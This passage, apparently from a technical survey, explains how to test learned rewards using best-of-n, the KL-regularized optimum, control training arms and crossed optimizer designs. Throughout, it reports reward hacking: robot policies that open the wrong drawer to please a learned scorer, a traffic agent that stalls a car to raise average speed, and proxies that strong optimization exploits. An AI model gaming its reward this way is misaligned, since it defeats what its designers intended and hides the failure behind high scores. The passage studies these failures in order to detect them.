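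In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) give a bound on how much true reward best-of-n loses relative to a better policy. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more candidates make a good one more likely. The other part grows as √(n·ε²), where ε² is the learned reward's average squared error on outputs from the starting policy. They tested this on school mathematics problems, where a correct answer defines the true reward, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidates per problem. Selecting with a weak reward model, OASST, left accuracy 5.6% below the starting model's, while selecting with ArmoRM left it 13.1% above. They drew 20,000 responses to each prompt once and resampled from that pool for every n and every reward.

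The decline at large n can also occur when performance isn't measured by average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure how often the selected output beats one from the starting policy. By that measure, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen, but a large n can still favour outputs that exploit the reward's errors.

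How the gap changes with n also indicates what kind of errors the reward makes. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward that either accepts or rejects each answer. If a fraction p of the model's answers are correct, and the reward accepts all of these and a fraction α of the wrong ones, accuracy approaches p/(p + (1 − p)α) as n grows. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, this ceiling is 0.68, whereas accuracy under the true reward would approach 1. A gap that persists at large n therefore points to wrongly accepted answers. If the reward instead rejects some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy still approaches 1, only more slowly, so a gap that disappears at large n points to wrongly rejected answers.

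Best-of-n can't test the reward on outputs that the starting policy never produces. If C had a probability of one in a million, 100 candidates would include it about once in 10,000 attempts, and the gap would be almost 0 even though M is 10. Reinforcement learning can reach such outputs gradually, by first making similar outputs more common. This may explain why, in the earlier case, three rewards did about equally well at best-of-n but two of them made the policy worse under PPO.

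### The closed-form optimum of KL-regularized training

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, language model training maximizes, for one prompt,

J(π) = average of R̂(y) under π − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution, which takes three steps to derive:

1. Write out the KL divergence, so that J(π) is the average under π of R̂(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).
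2. Since R̂(y) = β log exp(R̂(y)/β), the two terms combine into β log[π_ref(y) exp(R̂(y)/β)/π(y)].
3. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R̂(y)/β) over all outputs, and let π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R̂(y)/β)/Z. Substituting gives J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence has its minimum, 0, only when the two policies are equal, so the best policy is π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π\* as an updated belief, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(R̂/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers, so it gives the optimum for R as well as for R̂.

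For the kitchen robot with β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.2 × e⁷ = 219.3 for A, 0.79 × e⁵ = 117.2 for B and 0.01 × e⁹ = 81.0 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 417.6, gives the probabilities in the third row.

| β | A | B | C | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 79% | 1% | 5.16 |
| 4 | 29% | 69% | 2% | 5.63 |
| 1 | 53% | 28% | 19% | 6.38 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 2% | 72% | 2.71 |
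| 0.25 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.07 |

The last step of the derivation, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, lets us measure optimization failure. Suppose training with β = 1 gave a policy that produces A 30% of the time, B 68% and C 2%. This policy's average learned return is 5.68 and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.03, so J is 5.65. The maximum is log 417.6 = 6.03, so the run fell short by 0.39. The policy's true return is 5.72, compared with 6.38 for π\*, so poor training lowered true return by 0.66.

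Comparing π\* for R̂ with π\* for R then isolates the effect of the reward, but if both use the same β, a difference in the rewards' scale can look like misalignment. Unlike best-of-n, the formula depends on that scale, since doubling R̂ has the same effect as halving β. With β = 1, the optimum for R has a true return of 9.94, which makes the gap 3.57. But the true returns of A, B and C are more spread out than the learned ones, so the same β moves the policy further under R. Raising β for R to 2.25 corrects for this by giving both optima a KL divergence of 0.79 from the starting policy, and the gap falls to 2.33.

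Either gap measures the loss from optimizing R̂ perfectly under the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy for R̂ always chooses C and loses 10.

### Estimating the optimum by reweighting samples

A language model has far too many possible outputs to add up. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) describes the sum for Z as intractable. But an average over samples can stand in for it:

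1. Draw outputs y₁, …, y_N from the starting policy.
2. Give each one the weight wᵢ = exp(R̂(yᵢ)/β). The average weight estimates Z.
3. Estimate the true return of π\* as the weighted average Σ wᵢR(yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

The same samples can be reweighted for R and for any value of β, without training a policy.

The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few outputs then have nearly all the weight. The usual check is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ², which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. In the kitchen, 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 190 when β is 1 but only about 10 when β is 0.25.

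This check can't detect an output that is missing from the sample. In a sample of 100 outputs, there is a 37% chance that C never appears. At β = 0.25, the estimated true return would then be about 10, although the correct figure is 0.07. The effective sample size would be about 20, the typical number of As in the sample. If C appeared once, the effective sample size would be close to 1, so the misleading sample without C would look more reliable.

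Drawing outputs from π\*, rather than estimating its average return, also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues point out that rejection sampling, which accepts or discards each output from the starting policy at random, can need on the order of exp(R_max/β) samples, where rewards run from 0 to R_max. If R_max is 4, that is about 55 samples when β is 1 and nearly 9 million when β is 0.25. The exponential also magnifies errors in the reward. Agrawal and colleagues warn that overrating a flawed output can make it disproportionately likely under π\*. At β = 0.25, overrating an output by 1 multiplies its probability relative to other outputs by e⁴, or about 55.

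### Passing under weak optimization and failing under strong

In the kitchen, the learned reward improves behaviour at n = 10 and at β = 1, but ruins it at n = 1,000 and at β = 0.25. The corridor planner's behaviour similarly gets worse as it looks further ahead. None of these results involves a learning algorithm that failed. Weak optimization mostly chooses among common outputs, which the reward may rank well, while strong optimization selects the outputs with the highest learned reward overall, including outputs whose reward is wrong.

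Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimizing a proxy reward more strongly first raises and then lowers the true return. They used small environments, including grids, trees and random decision processes with up to 512 states. They optimized each proxy by value iteration and varied how strongly the policy favoured high-reward actions over random ones. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The proxies were blends of randomly generated rewards, not rewards fitted to human data, so we can't infer from this figure how common the problem is among learned rewards.

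The paper explains this geometrically. When the proxy and true rewards are moderately similar, policy changes that raise the proxy return tend at first to raise the true return too. But the environment limits how often a policy can visit each state. Once the policy reaches such a limit, it can raise the proxy return further only by moving along that limit, which may lower the true return.

A reward should therefore be tested under optimization at least as strong as it will face in use, which quickly becomes infeasible with best-of-n. Suppose reinforcement learning will move a language model to a KL divergence of 10 from its starting policy. The divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n, so it needs at least e¹¹, or about 60,000, candidates for each prompt to move as far. For a divergence of 20, it needs about 1.3 billion, so testing a reward at that strength requires training a policy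 on it.

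## Training with controls on a frozen reward

Researchers can't avoid reinforcement learning for most robots and games, or for language models that training will move far from their starting point. They can still learn more from it than a return gap by freezing R̂, holding everything else fixed, and adding control arms, which are extra sets of training runs that each change one thing.

### Freezing the reward and matching the runs

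Christiano and colleagues' method trains the reward and the policy together. The policy produces clips, people compare them, the researchers refit the reward, and the policy continues training on the new version. The final policy has learned from a series of rewards, so its good behaviour doesn't show that the last reward could train a new policy to do the task from scratch. Retraining tests this by freezing the last reward and training a new policy on it. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose rewards fail this test is at most a way of learning policies, with the reward as a training aid. That may be enough for someone who only needs the original policy in the original environment.

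Apart from the reward, all arms should share the starting policy, the optimizer and its settings, the amount of training and the evaluation episodes. In *CriticHack*, the study of drawer-opening robots, Luo and colleagues gave every arm of their main experiments 40 rounds of 126 episodes and tested all the final drawer policies on the same 512 random seeds. They always evaluated the last round's policy. Choosing each arm's best intermediate policy by true return would have hidden any late decline.

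The rewards also need to be on the same scale, because a learning rate that suits rewards near 1 may not suit rewards near 100. McKinney and colleagues rescale their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number never changes the optimal policy, but subtracting the mean can change it if episodes vary in length, just as adding 1 per step changed the lobby robot's optimal policy.

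The table lists five arms to set beside the run on R̂.

| Arm | What changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | R replaces R̂ | Whether this setup can learn the task at all |
| Network fitted to R | The same kind of network learns from R's values instead of human data | The cost of using any learned network |
| Shaped true reward | A potential-based term makes R easier to learn from | Whether training on plain R fell short |
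| Random reward | A coin toss replaces R̂ | Gains that need no information from the reward |
| Good start | Training on R̂ starts from a policy that already does well | Whether R̂ preserves good behaviour |

### Three versions of the true reward

If training on R itself brings no improvement, we can't learn much about R̂ from the experiment. Luo and colleagues ran this check on the drawer task, starting from a policy that succeeded 23% of the time. All four runs trained on the simulator's measure of task completion raised success by 12 to 19 percentage points, so the optimizer could learn the task. But the best of them still failed more than half the time, so T could still be large.

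**A network fitted to R** should have the same architecture, inputs and training situations as R̂, so that only the source of its training signal differs. Gleave and colleagues included such a reward in their PointMaze study. If the policy trained on it does as badly as π_R̂, the human data are probably not the main problem. Fitting another network to synthetic comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did, distinguishes performance lost to human mistakes from performance lost by learning from comparisons.

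The drawer study included a similar arm. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to 384 runs that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures, then trained policies on the classifier's output. Six such training runs raised success by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer. Replacing the simulator's signal with a learned score therefore didn't necessarily reduce the improvement by much. However, the classifier used different inputs from Robometer, and its training data included examples from policies trained on learned rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Robometer's training data.

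**A shaped version of R** has the same optimal policies as R. If training on it produces a policy whose true return is 3 higher than π_R's, then T is at least 3.

Shaping doesn't always help. In the drawer study, one version of the completion reward was given once, at the end of the episode, according to how far the drawer was open. A second version rewarded each increase in the opening as it happened. The increases add up to the final opening minus the initial one, so the two versions rank behaviours almost identically, with a small difference due to discounting (γ = 0.999). Three runs with the incremental reward raised success by 13.3 points on average, while a single run with the end-of-episode reward raised it by 19.1. Robometer's shortfall is 4.9 points against the incremental reward and 10.7 against the end-of-episode reward. One run is too few to establish which version is better,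 but the choice of baseline more than doubles the measured gap.

### Random rewards in language models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, on problems with known answers. The model initially solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 test problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

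If the coin toss were a learned reward under test, its return gap would be only 7.7 points. But it gives every answer the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that always answers wrongly. M is therefore as large as possible under the worst-case convention for ties. A learned reward with a return gap of less than 8 points on this model might contain no information about correctness.

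Much of the gain came from a behavior the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code, and the answers with code were correct more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share above 90%. Forcing every answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the baseline of better prompting, so the comparison should also include a well-prompted untrained model.

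It is less clear why random rewards strengthen such habits. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem, so random rewards raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this limit favours what the model already tends to do.

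Later papers disagree about the explanation:

- **Clipping is too weak.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model. They calculated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They suggest that stronger models gain more because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards do less damage.
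- **The model had seen the test.** *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found steady improvement only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.
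- **The starting model and the prompt matter.** Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic, which memorized test problems can't fully explain. They also trained two versions of a model on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the later version gained more.

The gains are also unreliable. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards usually did nothing for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and others, which found that random rewards didn't consistently help and that flaws in evaluation accounted for part of the reported gains. Mao and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints from the later stage of OLMo-2's pretraining, and the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. In the best case, four of the eight runs rose from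 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%.

A random-reward arm is useful whichever explanation is right, but it has to use the same model, prompts and test problems as the arm on R̂, with enough runs to measure a wide spread. The prompt alone can make a large difference. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

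### Wrong rewards in offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything new. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents this way, many of them on wrong rewards. The wrong rewards were all zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On several data sets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on these rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the data. Some did better than agents trained on the true reward.

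This happens partly because offline algorithms are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that actions leading outside the recorded data will turn out badly, so the agent learns to stay in situations the data cover. The Hopper data also contribute, because a recording stops when the robot falls and long recordings therefore come from robots that kept moving. An agent that tries to stay within the data learns not to fall, whatever reward it receives.

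Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. A recording ends early if the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm treats the end of a recording as a bad outcome, so it learns to go to the key whichever of the three wrong rewards it is trained on. Imitating the data fails because many of the recordings show bad routes.

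The effect disappears when the data don't favour good behaviour. The HalfCheetah recordings are all the same length, and policies trained on them with the wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Policies trained with the wrong rewards also did worse than those trained with the true reward on Hopper data from a mixture of policies, where there are many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor.

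Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards whenever researchers evaluate an offline algorithm. They score the results by dividing the best achievable return by the difference between that return and the worst return from the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong reward still gives 80, the score is 100/20 = 5; if the worst gives 0, the score is 1. A high score is a sign that a learned reward could do well on this data set even if it is wrong.

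A zero reward is a particularly clean control in offline reinforcement learning, because the agent can learn only from the data and the algorithm's pessimism. It is useless with GRPO, where a constant reward produces no update. Shao and colleagues confirmed this when they set the probability of a reward to zero and the model did not change.

### Starting from the good policy

The verification test scores a good reference policy with R̂ but doesn't search for anything better. Continuing to train that policy on R̂ adds the search. We then compare its true and learned returns before and after:

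- If the true return falls and the learned return rises, R̂ scores some worse behaviour above the good one, and training found it.
- If both returns stay about the same, and R̂ scores this policy above the one trained from scratch, then training from scratch failed.
- If both returns fall, the optimizer has damaged the policy, and the run is not evidence against R̂.

A second run that continues on R from the same policy shows whether the optimizer causes damage even with the right reward. Some of this damage is avoidable and comes from the value network, which PPO uses to predict future reward. If this network hasn't yet learned to predict R̂, its errors can spoil a good policy in the first few updates. Luo and colleagues reserved two of their 40 rounds for training the value network alone, and the same precaution makes sense here. In language model training, the penalty should still measure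 distance from the original starting policy, because otherwise this arm has a different objective from the others.

A good policy that stays good during training is weaker evidence about the reward than one that gets worse. The kitchen robot may keep clearing the table only because it never tries sweeping everything into the bin.

### Combining the arms

Suppose two kitchens each have a return gap of 6. As before, behaviours A, B and C have true returns of 10, 4 and 0. The table gives the true return after training in each arm.

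| Arm | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 10 |
| R with helpful shaping | 10 | 10 |
| Network fitted to R | 4 | 10 |
| Random reward | 0 | 0 |
| R̂ | 4 | 4 |
| R̂, starting from A | 10 | 4 |

In the first kitchen, the robot that started from A stayed there. Suppose its learned return was 7 and the robot trained from scratch got 5. Then training from scratch failed to maximize R̂. Training also stopped at B with a network fitted directly to R, so collecting more human comparisons is unlikely to help. The researcher should work on the optimizer or the network.

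In the second kitchen, the optimizer works well with a network fitted to R. The robot that started from A switched to B. If its learned return rose as it switched, R̂ scores B above A, and the human data are the first place to look for the cause. This is still an inference, because R̂ may also be harder to learn from than the network fitted to R.

The arms limit the possible values of M but don't determine which is correct. In the second kitchen, A isn't optimal for R̂, so M is 6 if B is optimal and 10 if C is. In the first kitchen, R̂ scores A above B, so M is 0 if it also scores A above C, and 10 if it scores C highest. No training run on R̂ has produced C in the first kitchen, and more runs of the same arms may never produce it.

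### Retraining HalfCheetah

McKinney and colleagues carried out the most direct study of retraining. They followed a design from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which froze the rewards learned on Atari games and trained new agents on them. They say that retraining in the 2018 study could fail even when the original agent had behaved well, but that the paper covered the test in only half a page and didn't examine what made failure more likely.

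The main experiment used HalfCheetah, whose true reward depends on forward speed and effort. A program generated the preferences from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry model, so human misunderstandings could not affect them. The researchers learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for total training of up to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new policies on each, giving 50 retrained policies per total.

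Longer training improved the original policies but made the retrained ones worse. Someone who judged the rewards by the original policies would have chosen those from the longest training, which were the worst at training new agents.

The clips may explain this. With 1 million steps, they ranged from bad running to good, but with 8 million, nearly all of them showed good running because the original policy had become good early on. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward then closely fits the differences between clips of good running but gives poor guidance to an untrained policy, whose movements look nothing like the clips.

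This explanation allows two faults. The reward may score some bad movement above good running, which is misalignment. Or it may score good running highest but give a policy starting from scratch no usable signal for learning it, in which case M could be 0. The retrained policies used the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, and the same settings as the originals. Soft actor-critic can fail under either fault, so retraining with it doesn't remove the confound. Scoring the original and retrained policies with the frozen reward would help separate the two faults, as would continuing to train the original policy on that reward.

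In a second experiment, the researchers calculated policies directly instead of training them. The environment was a 20-by-20 grid divided across the middle by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favoured staying in the inner half. For each frozen reward, they solved for the soft-optimal policy, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/0.1). An action whose value is 1 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy is close to optimal for the learned reward.

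With a single reward network, some of these policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. Poor exploration can't explain those failures, because the calculation involves no exploration. The original policies had mostly stayed in the inner half, so there was little data about the outer half, and some networks mistakenly assigned very high rewards there. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every recalculated policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policies' returns were nearly the same with either kind of reward, so they couldn't be used to tell which kind was safer.

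The HalfCheetah trend did not recur in another small grid, where longer original training did not significantly worsen the recalculated policies. The decline in HalfCheetah may have come partly from the learning algorithm, or the grid may have been too simple. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small grid, the original policy either finds the optimum or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether.

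### A controlled test on a drawer

Luo and colleagues' drawer study is a better model for a controlled experiment because it measures a specific failure as well as overall success. Their main starting policy opened the requested middle drawer in 17.2% of runs. In another 14.1%, it failed to open the middle drawer and pulled the upper drawer further open. They trained five policies on Robometer, five on task completion, and three on each of two other learned rewards. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

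| Training reward | Success | Failures that open the wrong drawer | All runs that open the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |
| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Success rates alone don't explain Robometer's smaller gain, but the types of failure are more informative. An algorithm that learned nothing from Robometer would have left wrong-drawer failures near 14%, but they rose to 25%. Some of the extra drawer opening is a side effect of training a more active robot, as the last column shows for task completion. We can use the control arm to subtract that part.

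A permutation test checks whether chance differences between runs could explain the result. If the choice of reward made no difference, all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five would be equally likely. All five Robometer runs increased wrong-drawer failures more than any completion run did. Only this division and the same one with the groups swapped are that extreme, so p = 2/252, or about 0.008. After three more runs on each reward, the separation was still complete across all sixteen runs, which gives p = 2/12,870, or about 0.0002.

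Scoring re-rendered images showed where the reward was at fault. After each run, the simulator returned the drawers not named in the instruction to their original positions and rendered new images for Robometer to score. This removed nearly all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Re-rendering the final scene without moving anything back did not, so the improvement came from hiding the wrong drawer's movement.

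The researchers' rule that training favours outcomes scoring above the runs they can replace follows from the closed-form optimum when optimization is gentle. For the main drawer experiment with Robometer, they applied this rule only after training. For the task of stacking a red cube next to a decoy, they applied it beforehand to three arrangements:

1. With the red cube in the first position and a decoy of nearly the same colour in the second, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. They predicted more wrong stacks, and this was the arrangement where the rate reached 69%. Training on the true signal reduced it to 0.
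2. With the two cubes swapped, they predicted no increase. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0, and success rose to 88%.
3. With the red cube back in the first position and training on both the similar decoy and a blue one, they again predicted no increase. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0, and success rose to 84%.

The reward model and optimizer were the same in all three cases, so swapping two cubes was enough to reverse the result. A researcher who had tested only the second arrangement would have seen no problem with Robometer.

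For the trials on a physical robot arm, the researchers fixed the main comparison in advance and did no further training. In each of 120 rounds, the arm ran the starting policy, a Robometer policy and a completion policy once each, in random order. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of its trials. The three Robometer policies, with 40 trials each, opened it in 9, 11 and 9 trials, and the three completion policies, also with 40 each, in 3, 5 and 4. The overall rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for the Robometer policies than for the completion policies, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0.

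These controls justify a causal conclusion about Robometer with this optimizer, budget and set of starting policies. They don't show how much of the 3.7-point difference in success comes from misalignment, or what would happen under stronger optimization.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives some idea of the second. The policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise from which it generates movements, so finding the best choice was easy. In one run, training on Robometer cut successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 and raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54. Training on task completion produced 54 successes, but Robometer scored that policy only 0.62 on average, compared with 0.79 for the policy trained on Robometer. Training had settled on the sequences that Robometer scored highest, so a failed search is unlikely to explain the gap of 50 successes, and most of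 it must come from the reward.

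## Varying the algorithm and analysing the runs

Luo and colleagues' two drawer experiments used the same learned reward, Robometer, but very different searches, and the gap was much larger when the search was easy. In a crossed design, the researcher makes this kind of comparison deliberately by training policies on every reward with every optimizer and scoring them all with R. The optimizers may differ in algorithm, or only in training budget or policy network size.

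### Two patterns of gaps

Suppose a researcher has a weak, a medium and a strong optimizer, and a reward learned from people's choices between video clips.

| True return after training | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On R | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| On the clip reward | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Return gap | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The gap between policies trained on the clip reward and on R disappears with the strong optimizer, so the most likely explanation is that the clip reward is harder to learn from than R but leads to the same behaviour in the end. With only the weak and medium optimizers, the researcher might have concluded that training on the clip reward lowers the score by 3 regardless of the optimizer.

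Another reward, learned from people's written ratings, gives the opposite pattern.

| True return after training | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On R | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| On the rating reward | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Return gap | −1 | 2 | 7 |

The weak optimizer does better with the rating reward than with R. The strong optimizer does much worse with the rating reward, although it does best of all with R. The rating reward probably gives its highest scores to some bad behaviour that only the strong optimizer finds.

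The decomposition explains the two patterns. M depends on the rewards, not the optimizer, so it is the same in every column. If 10 is the best possible true return and the strong optimizer finds an optimal policy for every reward, L and T are 0 in the last column and the gap there equals M. The other values can be calculated from the true returns.

| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 1 | 0 |
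| L for the clip reward (M = 0) | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| L for the rating reward (M = 7) | −3 | −4 | 0 |

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here the effect of the reward depends on the optimizer. From the weak optimizer to the strong one, the gap changes by −3 for the clip reward and by +8 for the rating reward. M is part of both gaps and cancels when we subtract them, so the interaction equals the change in L minus the change in T. We can use it to learn about M only if we also assume that the strong optimizer leaves little shortfall. A constant gap isn't evidence of misalignment either. The clip reward's gap stays at 3 from the weak optimizer to the medium one because L and T both fall by 4.

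### When the strong optimizer is not strong enough

All the optimizers may miss the same behaviour. If each explores by making small random changes to the robot's movements, none may discover how to sweep the dishes into the bin. The clip reward could then score sweeping highest, with an M of 10, and still produce the returns 2, 6 and 10. L would be −10 in the strong column, but a reader could not tell this from the table.

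The rating reward's pattern can also be misleading. The strong optimizer may have become unstable on that reward, perhaps because its learning rate didn't suit the reward's scale. The true return of 3 would then result from a training failure, and M could be 0.

The optimization verification test helps distinguish a misaligned reward from a failed optimizer. If the three policies trained on the rating reward have learned returns of 4, 6 and 9, the reward misorders the last two and is misaligned. If they have learned returns of 4, 6 and 2, the strong optimizer failed. A blind spot is harder to detect because there is no policy to score. The best protection is to use optimizers that search in different ways, such as a policy gradient method, a planner and a run that starts from a good policy. Running the same algorithm with three different budgets is a weaker test.

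An optimizer's strength also has to be measured, because the name of the algorithm does not determine it. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained PPO on HalfCheetah with policy networks of different sizes. A network with two layers of 64 units averaged 2,201, and one with layers of 400 and 300 units averaged −1,180. Three implementations of TRPO, a policy gradient method, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same size of network. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards differs greatly between algorithms, so an optimizer that is strong on R may be weak on R̂. For training on R̂, the researcher should therefore order the optimizers by the learned return they reach.

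### More capable agents and flawed rewards

In the best-known experiment on optimizer strength, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents had lower true returns. In four of those five, the true return dropped suddenly at some size, which they call a phase transition.

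In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes and the proxy favoured high average speed. Small networks merged the car they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Stopping it raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commute also got longer, because the stopped car never arrived.

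This is only half of a crossed design, since Pan and colleagues trained no agents on the true rewards. We can't tell how much a larger network would have gained by training on R, and so how much the gap grew. However, when they varied network size, the proxy return generally rose as the true return fell, so poor training of large networks doesn't explain the decline. Two of their other checks, finer control of the cars and more frequent testing for infection, are less conclusive because the true return fell while the proxy return stayed about the same. They show that the proxy gives similar scores to policies of different quality, but not that better optimization of the proxy does harm.

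Some flaws in the proxy rewards did no damage. One Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents usually flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points, although a few exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

Because of phase transitions, a crossed design that finds gaps of 0 at three network sizes does not rule out a large gap at a fourth. This is another reason to test a reward at the optimisation strength that will be used in practice.

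Karwowski and colleagues optimized with value iteration, so a failure to learn can't explain the falls in true return that they found. But about four-fifths of their cases showed no such fall, so the absence of a fall doesn't prove alignment. Under a misaligned reward, true return may rise steadily from 4 to 6 to 7 but level off too low.

They also derived a rule for stopping training before the true return falls. It needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards, treated as vectors after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. The rule tracks how fast the proxy return rises as the policy's pattern of visits to states and actions changes. Training stops once this rate drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector, because further optimization would then lower the return under some true reward within the bound. The rule prevented every fall in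 their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It is of limited use for diagnosis, because the researcher needs a bound on how far apart the rewards are before training starts.

Newer theory gives more reason to distrust success under weak optimization:

- *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward to an instrumental goal, meaning something useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its example, an agent can stay at the instrumental goal and collect a twentieth of the final reward on average. Reaching the real goal commits it to a very long wait elsewhere, which makes the average lower. The optimal policy for the proxy therefore never goes on to the real goal, so a small error in the reward produces a large M.
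- *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy, unless the designer specifies the proxy in astronomical detail. It also proves that however little detail the designer provides, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Good results from a weak optimizer are therefore compatible with a disastrous optimal policy.
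- *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a language model's learned reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious component. As the penalty for moving away from the starting policy weakens, the spurious component can dominate. The paper gives an example in which training produces fewer acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

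The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the decline to strong optimization moving the policy towards outputs that were rare in R̂'s training data. If so, R̂ should agree less with R on the strong optimizer's outputs than on the weak one's, which a researcher with access to R can check. But a high correlation doesn't rule out exploitation of the proxy. Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were less correlated for trained agents than for agents early in training, but the correlation was still clearly positive in most tasks, even where the agents exploited the proxy.

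### Counting training runs, not episodes

Each entry in a crossed table is an average over training runs, and runs with identical settings can differ greatly. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A test comparing the two groups' training curves gave p = 0.0016. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs by final performance and got p = 0.031, although both sets ran the same program. If one group in either experiment had trained on R̂, the researchers would have reported a return gap.

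Results can also vary between seeds when training large language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Two runs scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7, a larger difference than any change to the data or training recipe had made.

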